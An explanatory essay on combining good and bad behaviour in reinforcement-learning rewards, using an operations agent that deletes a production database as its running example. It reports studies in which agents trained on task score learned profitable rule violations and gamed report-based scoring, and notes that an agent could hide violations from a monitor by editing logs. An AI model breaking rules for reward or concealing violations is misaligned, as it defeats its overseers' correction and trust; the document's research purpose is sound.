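# Combining good and bad behaviour in the rewards of learned agents

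## Behaviour records, rewards and the points at which they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number to what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants and to train agents that run commands and operate software.

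An agent can do a lot of useful work and also cause serious harm in the same attempt, but the attempt usually gets a single score. Whoever designs the score has to decide how to combine the good and bad behaviour in that number. The two can be combined at several points in training, and at some of them this happens without a deliberate decision.

The running example is an operations agent, a language model with access to a company's servers. It completes 99 tasks worth +1 each, such as restarting a stalled service or clearing a full disk. It also deletes one production database, the live store on which the company's customers depend. The agent's behaviour record is everything it did, with the good and bad events marked. The deletion is a severe violation, meaning that its harm is far larger than the benefit of an ordinary completed task. Its penalty, $c$, has no fixed value in this example.

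### Policies, trajectories and returns

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes the situation, or state, as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training changes the policy by changing the network's weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. For the operations agent, the state is the text of the session so far, including the output of earlier commands. An action is either a whole command or a single token, one of the word fragments that make up a language model's output.

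A trajectory, also known as a rollout, is one run of the agent on a task, with every action and observation. The sum of the rewards along it is the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Seen from the start of the run, a disaster near the end therefore weighs much less than the same disaster near the beginning. Lambert reports that developers usually set $\gamma = 1$ in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chat assistants on people's judgements, because they treat the whole answer as a single action. Without discounting, the order of events does not affect the return, so deleting the database on the first task gives the same return as deleting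 it on the last.

### Reward models fitted to human choices

For some tasks a program can supply the reward, for instance by checking whether a service is running again. Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model, a second network whose score stands in for human judgement. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip they preferred. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the domains.

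To turn choices into scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. If the reward model gives two pieces of behaviour, $A$ and $B$, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If $r_A = 3$ and $r_B = 1$, the difference is 2 and the predicted probability that the rater picks $A$ is 0.88. The algorithm adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log P$ of each choice. If the rater picks $A$, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the rater picks $B$, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the network is larger.

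Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 103 and 101 predict the same choices as 3 and 1, so the scale has no natural zero separating acceptable conduct from harm. The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose one option over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose raters prefer a clear reply to a clumsy one 88% of the time, and a session that leaves a database intact to one where the agent deletes it 99% of the time. Fitted to those comparisons alone, the gaps are 2 and 4.6, which makes the deletion a little over twice as bad as the clumsy prose.

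Raters sometimes record how strongly they prefer one answer to another, but this information rarely reaches the model. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded ratings to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the training formula so that strong preferences would push scores further apart. The Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

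### Advantages and the comparison within a group

A reward of 5 means little until one knows what else the agent might have scored. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, the amount by which an action or a trajectory beat some baseline. In the family of algorithms most common for language models, the policy-gradient methods, the change to the weights $\theta$ has the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

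where the gradient term is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $A$ is the advantage. A positive $A$ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The magnitude sets how hard the push is.

Older methods train another large network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces that network with a comparison. The algorithm takes one task and lets the current policy attempt it several times (64 times per question in the DeepSeek run). It scores every attempt, subtracts the mean score of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

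$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When one score covers the whole attempt, every token in attempt $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The algorithm then updates the policy, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can move any token's probability.

DeepSeek developed this for written answers to mathematics questions. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to the rollouts of a model that calls tools while it reasons, with one reward per trajectory. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) write that training for agents has largely moved to comparisons of this kind. They also point out that if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If all of the operations agent's attempts at a task delete the database and earn the same penalty, the comparison does not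 discourage deleting it.

### Four places where good and bad merge

Someone has to record a bad event before it can be combined with good behaviour in a reward. Li and Shi trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with a reward that depended only on the final outcome and did not account for rules of conduct. The agents learned to solve the tasks, but on nearly every run they broke rules such as the requirement to check a precondition before acting. The discussion below assumes that the deletion is recorded.

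Good and bad behaviour are first combined in a rater's verdict. The rater has to choose between the session with 99 completed tasks and a deleted database and another with 70 completed tasks and no damage. Any weighing happens in the rater's head, and the training data keep only a single label. If the 99 tasks impress the rater enough to win the comparison, the deletion becomes part of a "chosen" example. Christiano and colleagues limited the problem by keeping their clips very short, but their formula still adds up the predicted reward over the whole clip and fits the total to one preference, so one verdict covers both the good moments and the bad ones.

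A developer can instead ask raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers separate assignments. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The initial dataset contained 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harm.

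Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data and used its score as the reward. The two collections conflicted enough that models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance when tested on the other. A single model trained on both learned to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. This is a good result for short conversations, but the output is one number, and a low score does not show whether the reply was useless or dangerous. A team that wants to keep that information trains a cost model, which scores only harm.

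Good and bad behaviour are also combined when rewards are summed over time. Suppose that a rule, rather than a rater, scores every event perfectly, giving +1 for each task and $-c$ for the database deletion. The return is $99 - c$. With $c = 50$ it is 49, the same as for an agent that completed 49 tasks and damaged nothing, so an algorithm that receives only the return cannot tell the two agents apart. A scoring rule that lets enough good behaviour offset a violation in this way is said to allow compensation. The value of $c$ determines how many tasks offset one deletion, here 50.

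The last place is the rescaling before the policy update. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, which is sensible because the fitted scores have no fixed zero. GRPO does something similar within each group, but it divides by the group's own standard deviation, so a very large penalty also increases the number it is divided by. With separate signals for benefit and harm, it also matters whether one rescales them before or after adding them. Li and Shi normalise the outcome reward and the penalties for individual bad actions separately before adding them, so that the reward for success does not drown out the rarer penalties.

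Keeping good and bad behaviour separate at one of these points does not keep them separate at the next. The Anthropic study separated the questions to raters but merged the answers in the reward model. A more careful team might train a reward model and a cost model, then subtract one score from the other at every step of the trajectory, so that the sum over time mixes them. Li and Shi keep two channels through the rescaling and combine them immediately afterwards. The signals must be combined somewhere, because the policy has one set of weights and every signal that is to have an effect must change those weights. A designer can choose how late to combine them and by what rule. Combining them early loses information that later steps cannot recover. Once a rater has clicked on the session with the deleted database, a cost model trained on that click cannot recover the objection to the deletion.

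### One long trajectory or a hundred short ones

The operations agent's record can come about in two ways, and training treats them very differently.

A behaviour record may be a single trajectory, such as one long session in which the agent works through a queue and deletes the database partway through. The good work and the violation then share a return. Suppose the penalty is 20, and the other seven sessions in a group of eight each completed 60 tasks and did no damage. The session with the deletion scores 79 after the penalty, well above the group's mean of about 62. Its advantage is positive, so GRPO with one reward per session makes every token in it more likely, including those of the command that deleted the database.

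A record may also span a hundred trajectories, one per task, of which 99 score +1 and one, in which the agent deleted the database, scores −20. Training normally scores each trajectory separately. GRPO compares the deletion run with other attempts at the same task, and if those attempts completed the task without deleting the database, the deletion run's advantage is negative. The 99 successes are in other groups, so they don't affect that advantage. Standard training algorithms don't treat a long clean record as a reason for leniency, as people often do. Past good conduct can offset a violation only if the scoring rule includes it, for example by showing raters the agent's history, or if scores are averaged across trajectories.

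Training always involves an average, though, because it maximises the expected return, which the algorithm estimates as the mean over a batch of trajectories. Over the hundred tasks that mean is $(99 - c)/100$, or 0.49 when $c = 50$. A cautious policy that finishes 40 tasks, leaves the other 60 undone and never deletes anything averages 0.40, so it scores lower than the policy that destroys a database once in a hundred tasks.

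Whether this matters in practice depends on what else the policy could learn. If it can avoid the deletion and keep the 99 successes, the negative advantage on the bad run pushes it to do so, and the average rises too. The problem arises when the same habit produces both outcomes. For example, running commands without asking for confirmation speeds up ordinary tasks but occasionally deletes a database. Updates from the good runs then strengthen the habit while the update from the bad run weakens it, and the net effect depends on the size of $c$ and how often the accident happens.

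## How much good work offsets one severe violation in a summed reward

Every finite penalty in a summed reward determines how much good behaviour is needed to offset one violation. With the penalty $c$ at 50, the operations agent that completes 99 tasks and deletes the database still scores 49, which is higher than the score of an agent that completes 40 tasks and damages nothing.

Raising the penalty increases the number of completed tasks needed to offset a deletion, but enough tasks can still offset it. At $c = 1{,}000$, an agent with 1,041 completed tasks and one deletion scores 41, which again beats the score of 40 for the record with no deletions. This only matters if some agent could complete 1,041 tasks in the period the score covers. If the queue holds at most 99 tasks, any penalty above 99 gives every record with a deletion a lower score than doing nothing.

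The exchange rate also determines how much risk of a violation an extra task can outweigh. Suppose that skipping a confirmation prompt lets the agent complete $g$ more tasks per session and adds a probability $q$ of deleting the database. Skipping raises the expected return whenever $g > qc$. At $c = 50$, one extra task per session outweighs any added risk below 2%. A risk just under that limit means losing about one database every fifty sessions in exchange for fifty more restarted services. Few companies would knowingly accept that trade, but a designer who assigns −50 to deleting the database makes the reward function favour it.

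### Reading the accepted risk off a reward function

For self-driving cars, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out how to find this risk before training anything. Their test compares three trips: the car reaches its destination safely, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Let $G$ be the return of a trip and $p$ the probability of a crash. The test looks for the $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

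$$p\,G_{\text{crash}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{safe}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{safe}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

Driving scores better than leaving the car parked as long as the probability of a crash on each trip is below $p$. In an example from the paper, a crash returns −10, a parked car −5 and a safe trip 10. This gives $p = 15/20 = 0.75$, so driving is the better choice until the car crashes on three trips out of four. On a 1 km route, that is one collision every 0.83 km, because for each crash the car completes an average of a third of a safe trip, plus the half trip that ended in the crash.

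Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructed ten of the reward functions in detail, largely by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return from crashing halfway through a trip with the return from staying parked. Crashing had the higher return in seven of the nine (including one from a racing video game, which real-world safety standards don't fit), so setting off scored better even when a crash was certain. In a 2018 system called CIRL, for example, ten times a second the car earned points equal to its speed in km/h, and it lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or another vehicle. At 60 km/h, it earned enough to offset a collision in under 0.2 seconds.

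The other two reward functions score a parked car higher than a certain crash, but their indifference points are still alarming. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, deducted 1 point per second and a collision penalty that rose with the square of the speed. On its 40-metre trips, a safe drive returned about −31, a parked car −120 and a crash about −2,342. (The paper prints −516 for the crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which also yields the paper's reported probability.) The indifference point is a crash on 3.8% of trips, or one every 1.02 km. The remaining system, which learned to cross intersections with a collision penalty of 10, has an indifference point of one crash every 0.11 km.

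As a human comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would still score better than a parked one.

These figures are rough. The researchers had to assume the length of several routes, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the original teams had used it in training. The test also evaluates only the reward function, and a car trained on a bad one may drive better than the test suggests. A crash ends the trip, so the car loses whatever reward the rest of the trip would have earned. In CIRL, a full trip returned 36,000 and a trip with a crash halfway returned 16,900, so an agent that could avoid the crash without losing much progress had a strong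 incentive to do so. The low penalty is a problem when avoiding the crash means giving up a lot of progress.

Nobody seems to have chosen these exchange rates. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms by hand until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money instead, so that the terms add up without weights. Public agencies already price small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. The operations agent's database would be easier to price, since a company can estimate what an outage and a recovery cost.

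### When waiting costs more than a collision

Summed rewards usually include penalties for things other than violations, such as delay, and these small penalties accumulate. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but the learning agent loses a little reward at every step, and after a long enough wait the total loss exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. The collision also ends the episode, which stops the delay penalties.

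The intersection reward subtracted 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, so 200 seconds of waiting lowered the total as much as a crash. The original researchers stopped each attempt after 20 or 60 seconds, which kept the waiting penalty at 3 or less. They also used a discount factor of 0.99, which limits the penalty for even an endless wait to about 1. If a developer reused these numbers without the time limit or the discounting, a collision would score better than waiting more than 200 seconds.

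In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) write that adjusting the weights may mitigate the problem but cannot fully resolve it. This is true when the wait has no upper limit and later rewards are not discounted, because the accumulated penalty for waiting eventually exceeds any finite collision penalty. If the wait cannot exceed $T$ steps, with a penalty of $w$ per step, a collision penalty above $wT$ makes crashing worse than waiting. Their own reward removes the penalty for running out of time, so an agent loses no reward if time runs out while it waits for other vehicles to pass. They also scale the collision penalty with speed and add a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles. At simulated intersections without traffic signals, collision rates fell by 21% on average relative to the rewards they compared against. Because they changed several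 things at once, this figure does not isolate the effect of removing the time-out penalty.

The operations agent can face the same choice. Suppose it loses 0.01 points for every minute a task stays open, and a risky command needs approval from an engineer who is away for the weekend. Waiting 48 hours loses it 28.8 points. If the penalty for running the command without approval is 20 points, the agent scores higher by running it than by waiting.

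### The penalty that changes the best policy

In all these cases, what matters is how the penalty compares with the reward an agent gains by breaking the rule. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, states the condition exactly. Take all the trajectories an agent could produce on a task and divide them into those that comply with the rules and those that contain a violation. Let $V_c$ be the highest score among the compliant ones and $V_s$ the highest among the violating ones. Now subtract a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from every violating trajectory. The compliant scores stay as they were, and the best violating score drops to $V_s - \lambda$. The best compliant trajectory therefore wins exactly when

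$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

Suppose the operations agent can complete 99 tasks if it skips confirmations and causes one deletion, or 90 if it asks each time. The gap is 9, so a penalty of 10 for the deletion is enough to make asking score higher. If asking limits the agent to 40 tasks, the gap is 59 and a penalty of 50 is too small, as it was above.

This condition does not include the harm done by the deletion. A penalty has to outweigh the reward gained from the violation, so a minor breach that earns a lot of reward needs a larger penalty than a catastrophe that earns little. A designer who sets penalties in proportion to harm may therefore deter catastrophes but not minor breaches that earn a lot of reward.

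### Testing the threshold on a language model

Shen tested a penalty of this kind on tasks designed so that breaking a rule can raise the score. In one group of tasks, the agent must complete computing jobs using local computation and calls to an external service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the tools do not enforce the limit, and extra calls still get more work done. For each task, Shen checked that a compliant run could reach the goal and that some violating run scored higher than any compliant run could.

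The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. One version's reward was the task score alone. Another's was the task score, with a flat penalty of 1 subtracted if its history contained any violations. Neither version saw demonstrations of compliant work.

The main test used 24 computing tasks the models had not trained on, each in two versions that differed only in the number of calls permitted. Each model made 48 attempts under the lower call limit and 48 under the higher one. Shen counted a violation as "certified profitable" if the run scored above the best compliant score, or above a proven upper bound on that score. Safe completion means reaching the task's minimum goal without any violation.

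| Measure | Before training | Trained on task score only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified profitable violations (restricted) | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Any violation (restricted) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Safe completion (restricted) | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done (restricted) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done (expanded permission) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the minimum goal in every restricted attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Training on the task score made the model more capable and much less compliant, even though the instructions stated the limit. The model trained with the penalty did slightly more work than the untrained one under the restricted permission and considerably more under the expanded one. It had not simply learned to avoid the external service, since on one task it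 made 9 calls under the low limit and 17 under the higher one, and its completed work rose from 0.708 to 1.

Four of the 48 restricted attempts by the penalised model still broke the limit, and none gained from it. In this test, the penalty had eliminated the violations that brought a gain, and those that remained were closer to mistakes. A penalty of 1 is also large for these tasks. In one case that Shen worked out, the best compliant score was 0.87 and a known violating run scored 0.91.

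The penalised model's restraint carried over to some new situations. Across several restricted limits and two wordings of the rule, it committed 1 certified profitable violation in 288 attempts, compared with 135 for the model trained on the task score alone. It safely completed 89.1% of release tasks whose rules changed partway through, a kind of task absent from its training, compared with about 67% for the untrained model and 53.1% for the task-trained model. When permissions changed as well as rules, it safely completed only 56%, compared with 45% for the task-trained model.

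In training on the task score alone, Shen also varied how often breaking a rule raised that score. With the same amount of training, a model that could gain from a violation on 25% of its tasks committed such violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts, and one that could gain on every task did so in 81.3%. The ordinary tasks only delayed the behaviour, and the model on the 25% mixture had reached 97.9% after 128 updates. Since GRPO compares only attempts at the same task, honest work on the ordinary tasks doesn't count against a violation that raises the score elsewhere.

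Adding the penalty late worked much less well. Shen took a model that had already learned to violate and trained it further, either on the task score or with the penalty. On the computing tasks, 44 of 48 restricted attempts contained a violation after more training on the task score, and 34 of 48 (about 71%) did after training with the penalty. The rate was 8.3% when training with the penalty began from a fresh start.

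GRPO's comparison of attempts within a group is one plausible explanation, though Shen does not test it. If every attempt in a group contains a violation, the penalty cancels out of the advantages, and the update still favours the most productive attempt. At a violation rate of 44 in 48, about half of all groups of eight would contain no compliant attempt.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The model is small, and Shen says that stronger models may start out safer and handle simple rules more reliably. It is untested whether the increase in violations from task-only training grows with model size. Each comparison also uses only one trained model per condition, so the results don't show how much the effects would vary between training runs.

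### Penalties when violations are a matter of chance

An agent in Shen's tasks can avoid every violation if it chooses to. Elsewhere even a careful agent has accidents, and training has to choose between policies with different accident rates. Suppose the safer policy lowers the probability of disaster by $\delta$ and gives up $g$ in other reward. The penalty then favours the safer policy only if $\delta c > g$, or

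$$c > \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Before penalties, the policy that deletes a database once in a hundred tasks earns 0.59 more per task than the cautious policy, which finishes 40% of its tasks. The penalty for a deletion must therefore exceed 0.59/0.01, again 59, for the cautious policy to earn more. This threshold rises as deletions become rarer, and would be about 6,000 if the faster policy deleted a database once in ten thousand tasks and completed the rest.

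Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL* (short for reward-only safe reinforcement learning), looked for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards within a given range. In their setting, a run ends when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as the environment allows, which may be above zero. The reward they assign to unsafe states, the "Minmax penalty", is

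$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards for a single step. $D$, the diameter, is the longest expected length of a run from any state under any policy that eventually finishes. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across all starting states, in the chance of ending safely, and $C$ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The formula has the same structure as $g/\delta$. The product of $D$ and the reward range bounds what an agent could gain during a run, and $C$ stands for the smallest improvement in safety that the penalty has to make worthwhile.

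Their simplest example has four states. The agent starts two steps from the goal and one step from an unsafe state, and each step toward the goal gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the best policy goes straight there, because that ends the run sooner. A reward below −2 for the unsafe state makes going to the goal the better choice. When the researchers add randomness that can delay the agent on its way to the goal, the safe route takes longer on average, so the penalty must be larger to keep that route the better choice.

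According to the paper's theorem, any penalty harsher than the bound makes the optimal policy safe, and any milder penalty makes it unsafe. The second claim is too strong in general. Where the safest route also earns the most, no special penalty is needed, and the paper's own example includes milder penalties that work. The bound is better read as a worst-case guarantee, which can require a very large penalty. If the operations agent earns between 0 and 1 per step, runs last up to 100 steps, and $C$ is 0.01, the formula gives a penalty of 10,000.

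Calculating $D$ and $C$ requires knowledge of every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. Their algorithm tracks the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest. If accidents continue, the predicted values fall and the penalty grows. The estimate leaves out $C$, so it is exact only for predictable environments.

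In a small grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, the researchers varied the penalty from 0 to −5. Small penalties led to more failures, and large ones made training longer. They also report that, in simulated robot navigation, their method of adapting the penalty reached goals while avoiding hazards better than methods that limit harm separately, which often violated their limits. The agent has to enter unsafe states during training for the penalty to adapt, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a company's live servers.

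### What a well-set sum depends on

A summed reward is easy to use because it needs no second objective and works with existing training algorithms. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that a separate cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so a developer may as well improve the reward. Shen's results partly support this argument. Subtracting 1 for any recorded violation, from the start of training, produced a model that did more useful work than the original and broke the rules less often.

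Those results come from a simulator that recorded every violation. If a monitor catches only a fraction $d$ of them, the expected penalty falls to $d\lambda$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed the reward gap divided by $d$. A monitor that catches one deletion in ten therefore needs a penalty ten times as large. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because compliant runs are sometimes penalised too. This calculation assumes that the agent cannot influence what the monitor catches. If the agent can hide a violation, for example by editing a log, the run with the hidden violation keeps its full score however large the penalty is.

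A task score can fail in the same way. In another group of Shen's tasks, the agent had to repair software and publish a report on the repair, and the score depended on the report. Training on that score raised violations from 1 in 48 attempts to all 48, while performance on the actual repairs under full permission fell from 0.926 to 0.208. A model trained with the penalty committed no violations in 48 restricted attempts and reached 0.808 on actual repairs. The penalty worked because the simulator kept a record of the agent's actions that didn't depend on the reports.

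The reward gap is harder to know outside a constructed task. Shen had to find or bound the best compliant score and produce a violating run that beat it. In real operations work, nobody can list all the ways to break a rule, let alone identify the one that earns the most reward. An upper limit on the available reward can be enough for a designer to set the penalty. Balogh (2026) identifies this condition in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, where a fixed penalty can be sufficient if the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough, but not if those values can grow without limit. Capping the reward per session would provide this limit. Without a cap, a penalty that was large enough for last year's agent may be too small for one that completes ten times as many tasks.

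When the gap is unknown, a designer can set the penalty far above any plausible value. This is reasonable if the agent can reliably avoid the violation and still do its work, as in Shen's tasks. If it can't, a very large penalty slows learning and may teach the agent to do nothing, and an infinite penalty creates other problems.

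## Whether one number can express that some violations must never be traded

An infinite penalty, seemingly the simplest way to write "never" into a reward, makes the ranking of policies useless. If deleting a database carries an infinite penalty, every policy with any chance of deleting it has an expected return of minus infinity. A policy that deletes it once in a million sessions then ties with one that deletes it every time. Expected utility theory describes fairly exactly what a single number can express, and therefore whether some other reward could do better.

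### The reward hypothesis and its five premises

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one number the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries. A lottery here is a set of possible histories of a run with a probability for each, since the same policy can lead to different runs. One policy is better than another if it produces a better lottery. Four premises about the ranking come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games in the 1940s:

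- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. "These can't be compared" is not an option.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change their order. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets to choose at all, its choice on heads should not depend on what happens on tails.
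- Continuity: if A is best, C is worst and B lies between them, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking meets these four conditions if and only if one can assign each history a number, its utility, so that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. Utility applies to a whole history, while reinforcement learning adds up rewards for single steps. One could define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but that change might depend on everything that happened earlier.

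Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth premise, "temporal $\gamma$-indifference". In its simplest version, a run has two possible continuations, each with probability one half, and one of them will begin with some extra event, such as clearing a disk. The ranking must be indifferent about which one gets it. In the general version, the event $t$ may also scale down the importance of everything after it by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. A ranking meets all five conditions exactly when the utility of a run that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$ has the form

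$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The fifth premise already excludes some reasonable attitudes to violations. A company may regard a second deletion as worse than the first, because somebody should have fixed the problem by then. Under this formula, an earlier deletion can reduce the difference a later one makes but cannot increase it. This is easy to repair, because Bowling and colleagues let a designer compute the reward from observations the agent doesn't have. These can include a running count of deletions, which makes the second deletion a different event from the first.

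### The premise that every risk has a price

Continuity is harder to repair. The company ranks three sessions of the operations agent from best to worst: 99 tasks and no deletion, 40 tasks and no deletion, and 99 tasks with a deletion. Continuity requires that, at some probability of deletion above zero, a gamble between the best and worst sessions is exactly as good as getting the 40-task session for certain. At any lower probability, the gamble is better.

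Under the test that Knox and colleagues applied to cars, a penalty of $c$ gives a break-even probability of $59/c$. This probability is 5.9% at $c = 1{,}000$ and 59 in a million at $c = 1{,}000{,}000$, and no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

Most people seem to accept continuity in practice, even when the worst outcome is death. They drive across town to save a little money, even though the trip slightly raises their chance of a fatal crash. The company also accepts it if it deploys the agent, since leaving the agent switched off would remove the risk that it deletes anything.

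Someone may still hold that no amount of routine work justifies any increase in the chance of losing customers' data. This person rejects continuity but isn't incoherent, because their ranking can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. However, no single reward can represent that ranking.

### Utilities in order of priority

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three premises still guarantee expected utilities, but the utility of an outcome becomes a list of numbers. One compares these lists in lexicographic order, the way a dictionary orders words. The first entry decides, and each later entry matters only when all earlier entries are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem.

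When the first entry in a list always takes priority over the second, it may be impossible to combine them into one number that preserves the ranking. Suppose the first entry is the probability of avoiding a deletion and the second is the number of tasks completed, from 0 to 99. For each probability, a formula would need an interval running from its score for 0 tasks to its score for 99, and the intervals for different probabilities could not overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so each probability would need a different fraction. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such formula exists. This argument relies on probabilities varying continuously. If there are only finitely many options, one number can always preserve the ranking.

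Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition, which they call Safety First, under which it has exactly two entries. There is an outcome $o^\dagger$ so bad that for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ that exclude it, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q$$

The worst safe prospect is therefore better than the best prospect with any chance of $o^\dagger$. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and they are not all equally good, no scalar reward can represent this ranking. A pair of numbers can, if the second entry is compared only when the first entries are equal. A safe outcome gets $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is its ordinary utility, and $o^\dagger$ gets $(-1, 0)$. The expected first entry is then minus the probability of disaster. A policy that has a 2% chance of a deletion and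 otherwise completes 99 tasks scores $(-0.02,\ 97.02)$, so it ranks below a cautious policy that scores $(0,\ 40)$.

They illustrate the resulting behaviour with a four-step planning problem in which some states carry a 10% risk of disaster. From one starting state, the best policy takes the safer route even though it leads away from a large reward. From another, both routes are equally dangerous, so the best policy goes for the reward.

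The two-entry version ranks all runs that contain the disaster as equally bad, so nothing the agent does after the disaster affects its reward. An operations agent that has deleted one database would have no incentive to restore it from a backup or to avoid deleting another. Since real sessions continue after an accident, a designer would do better to put the expected number of unrepaired deletions in the first entry, which Hausner's theorem allows.

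### What a limit on harm gives up

A more familiar way to express "never", or "almost never", is to have the agent complete as many tasks as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. This constraint breaks continuity, because a plan goes from acceptable to unacceptable at the limit. Bowling and colleagues show with a four-outcome example that it also breaks independence.

The operations agent can run into the same problem. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of deletion. Plan A completes 60 tasks with a 1% chance, and plan B completes 99 with a 2% chance, so only A is allowed. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out the plan or does nothing. B then has a 1% chance of deletion and completes 49.5 tasks on average, while A completes 30. Both are within the limit, and B is better. Adding the same chance of doing nothing to both plans has reversed their order.

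Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) examined what this means for the reward hypothesis. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent moving between states.) His example has two states, left and right, and two rewards, one to maximise and one that must be at least 0 on average. An agent on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. An agent already on the right earns +1 on both. For simplicity, only the first step counts.

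If every run starts on the left, the agent must never move. If half the runs start on the right, those runs earn enough of the constrained reward to let the agent move every time it starts on the left. If three-quarters start on the left, the best policy moves in a third of those runs, so it must randomise. The best behaviour in the left state thus depends on how often runs start elsewhere, because a limit on average harm lets harmless runs offset harmful ones.

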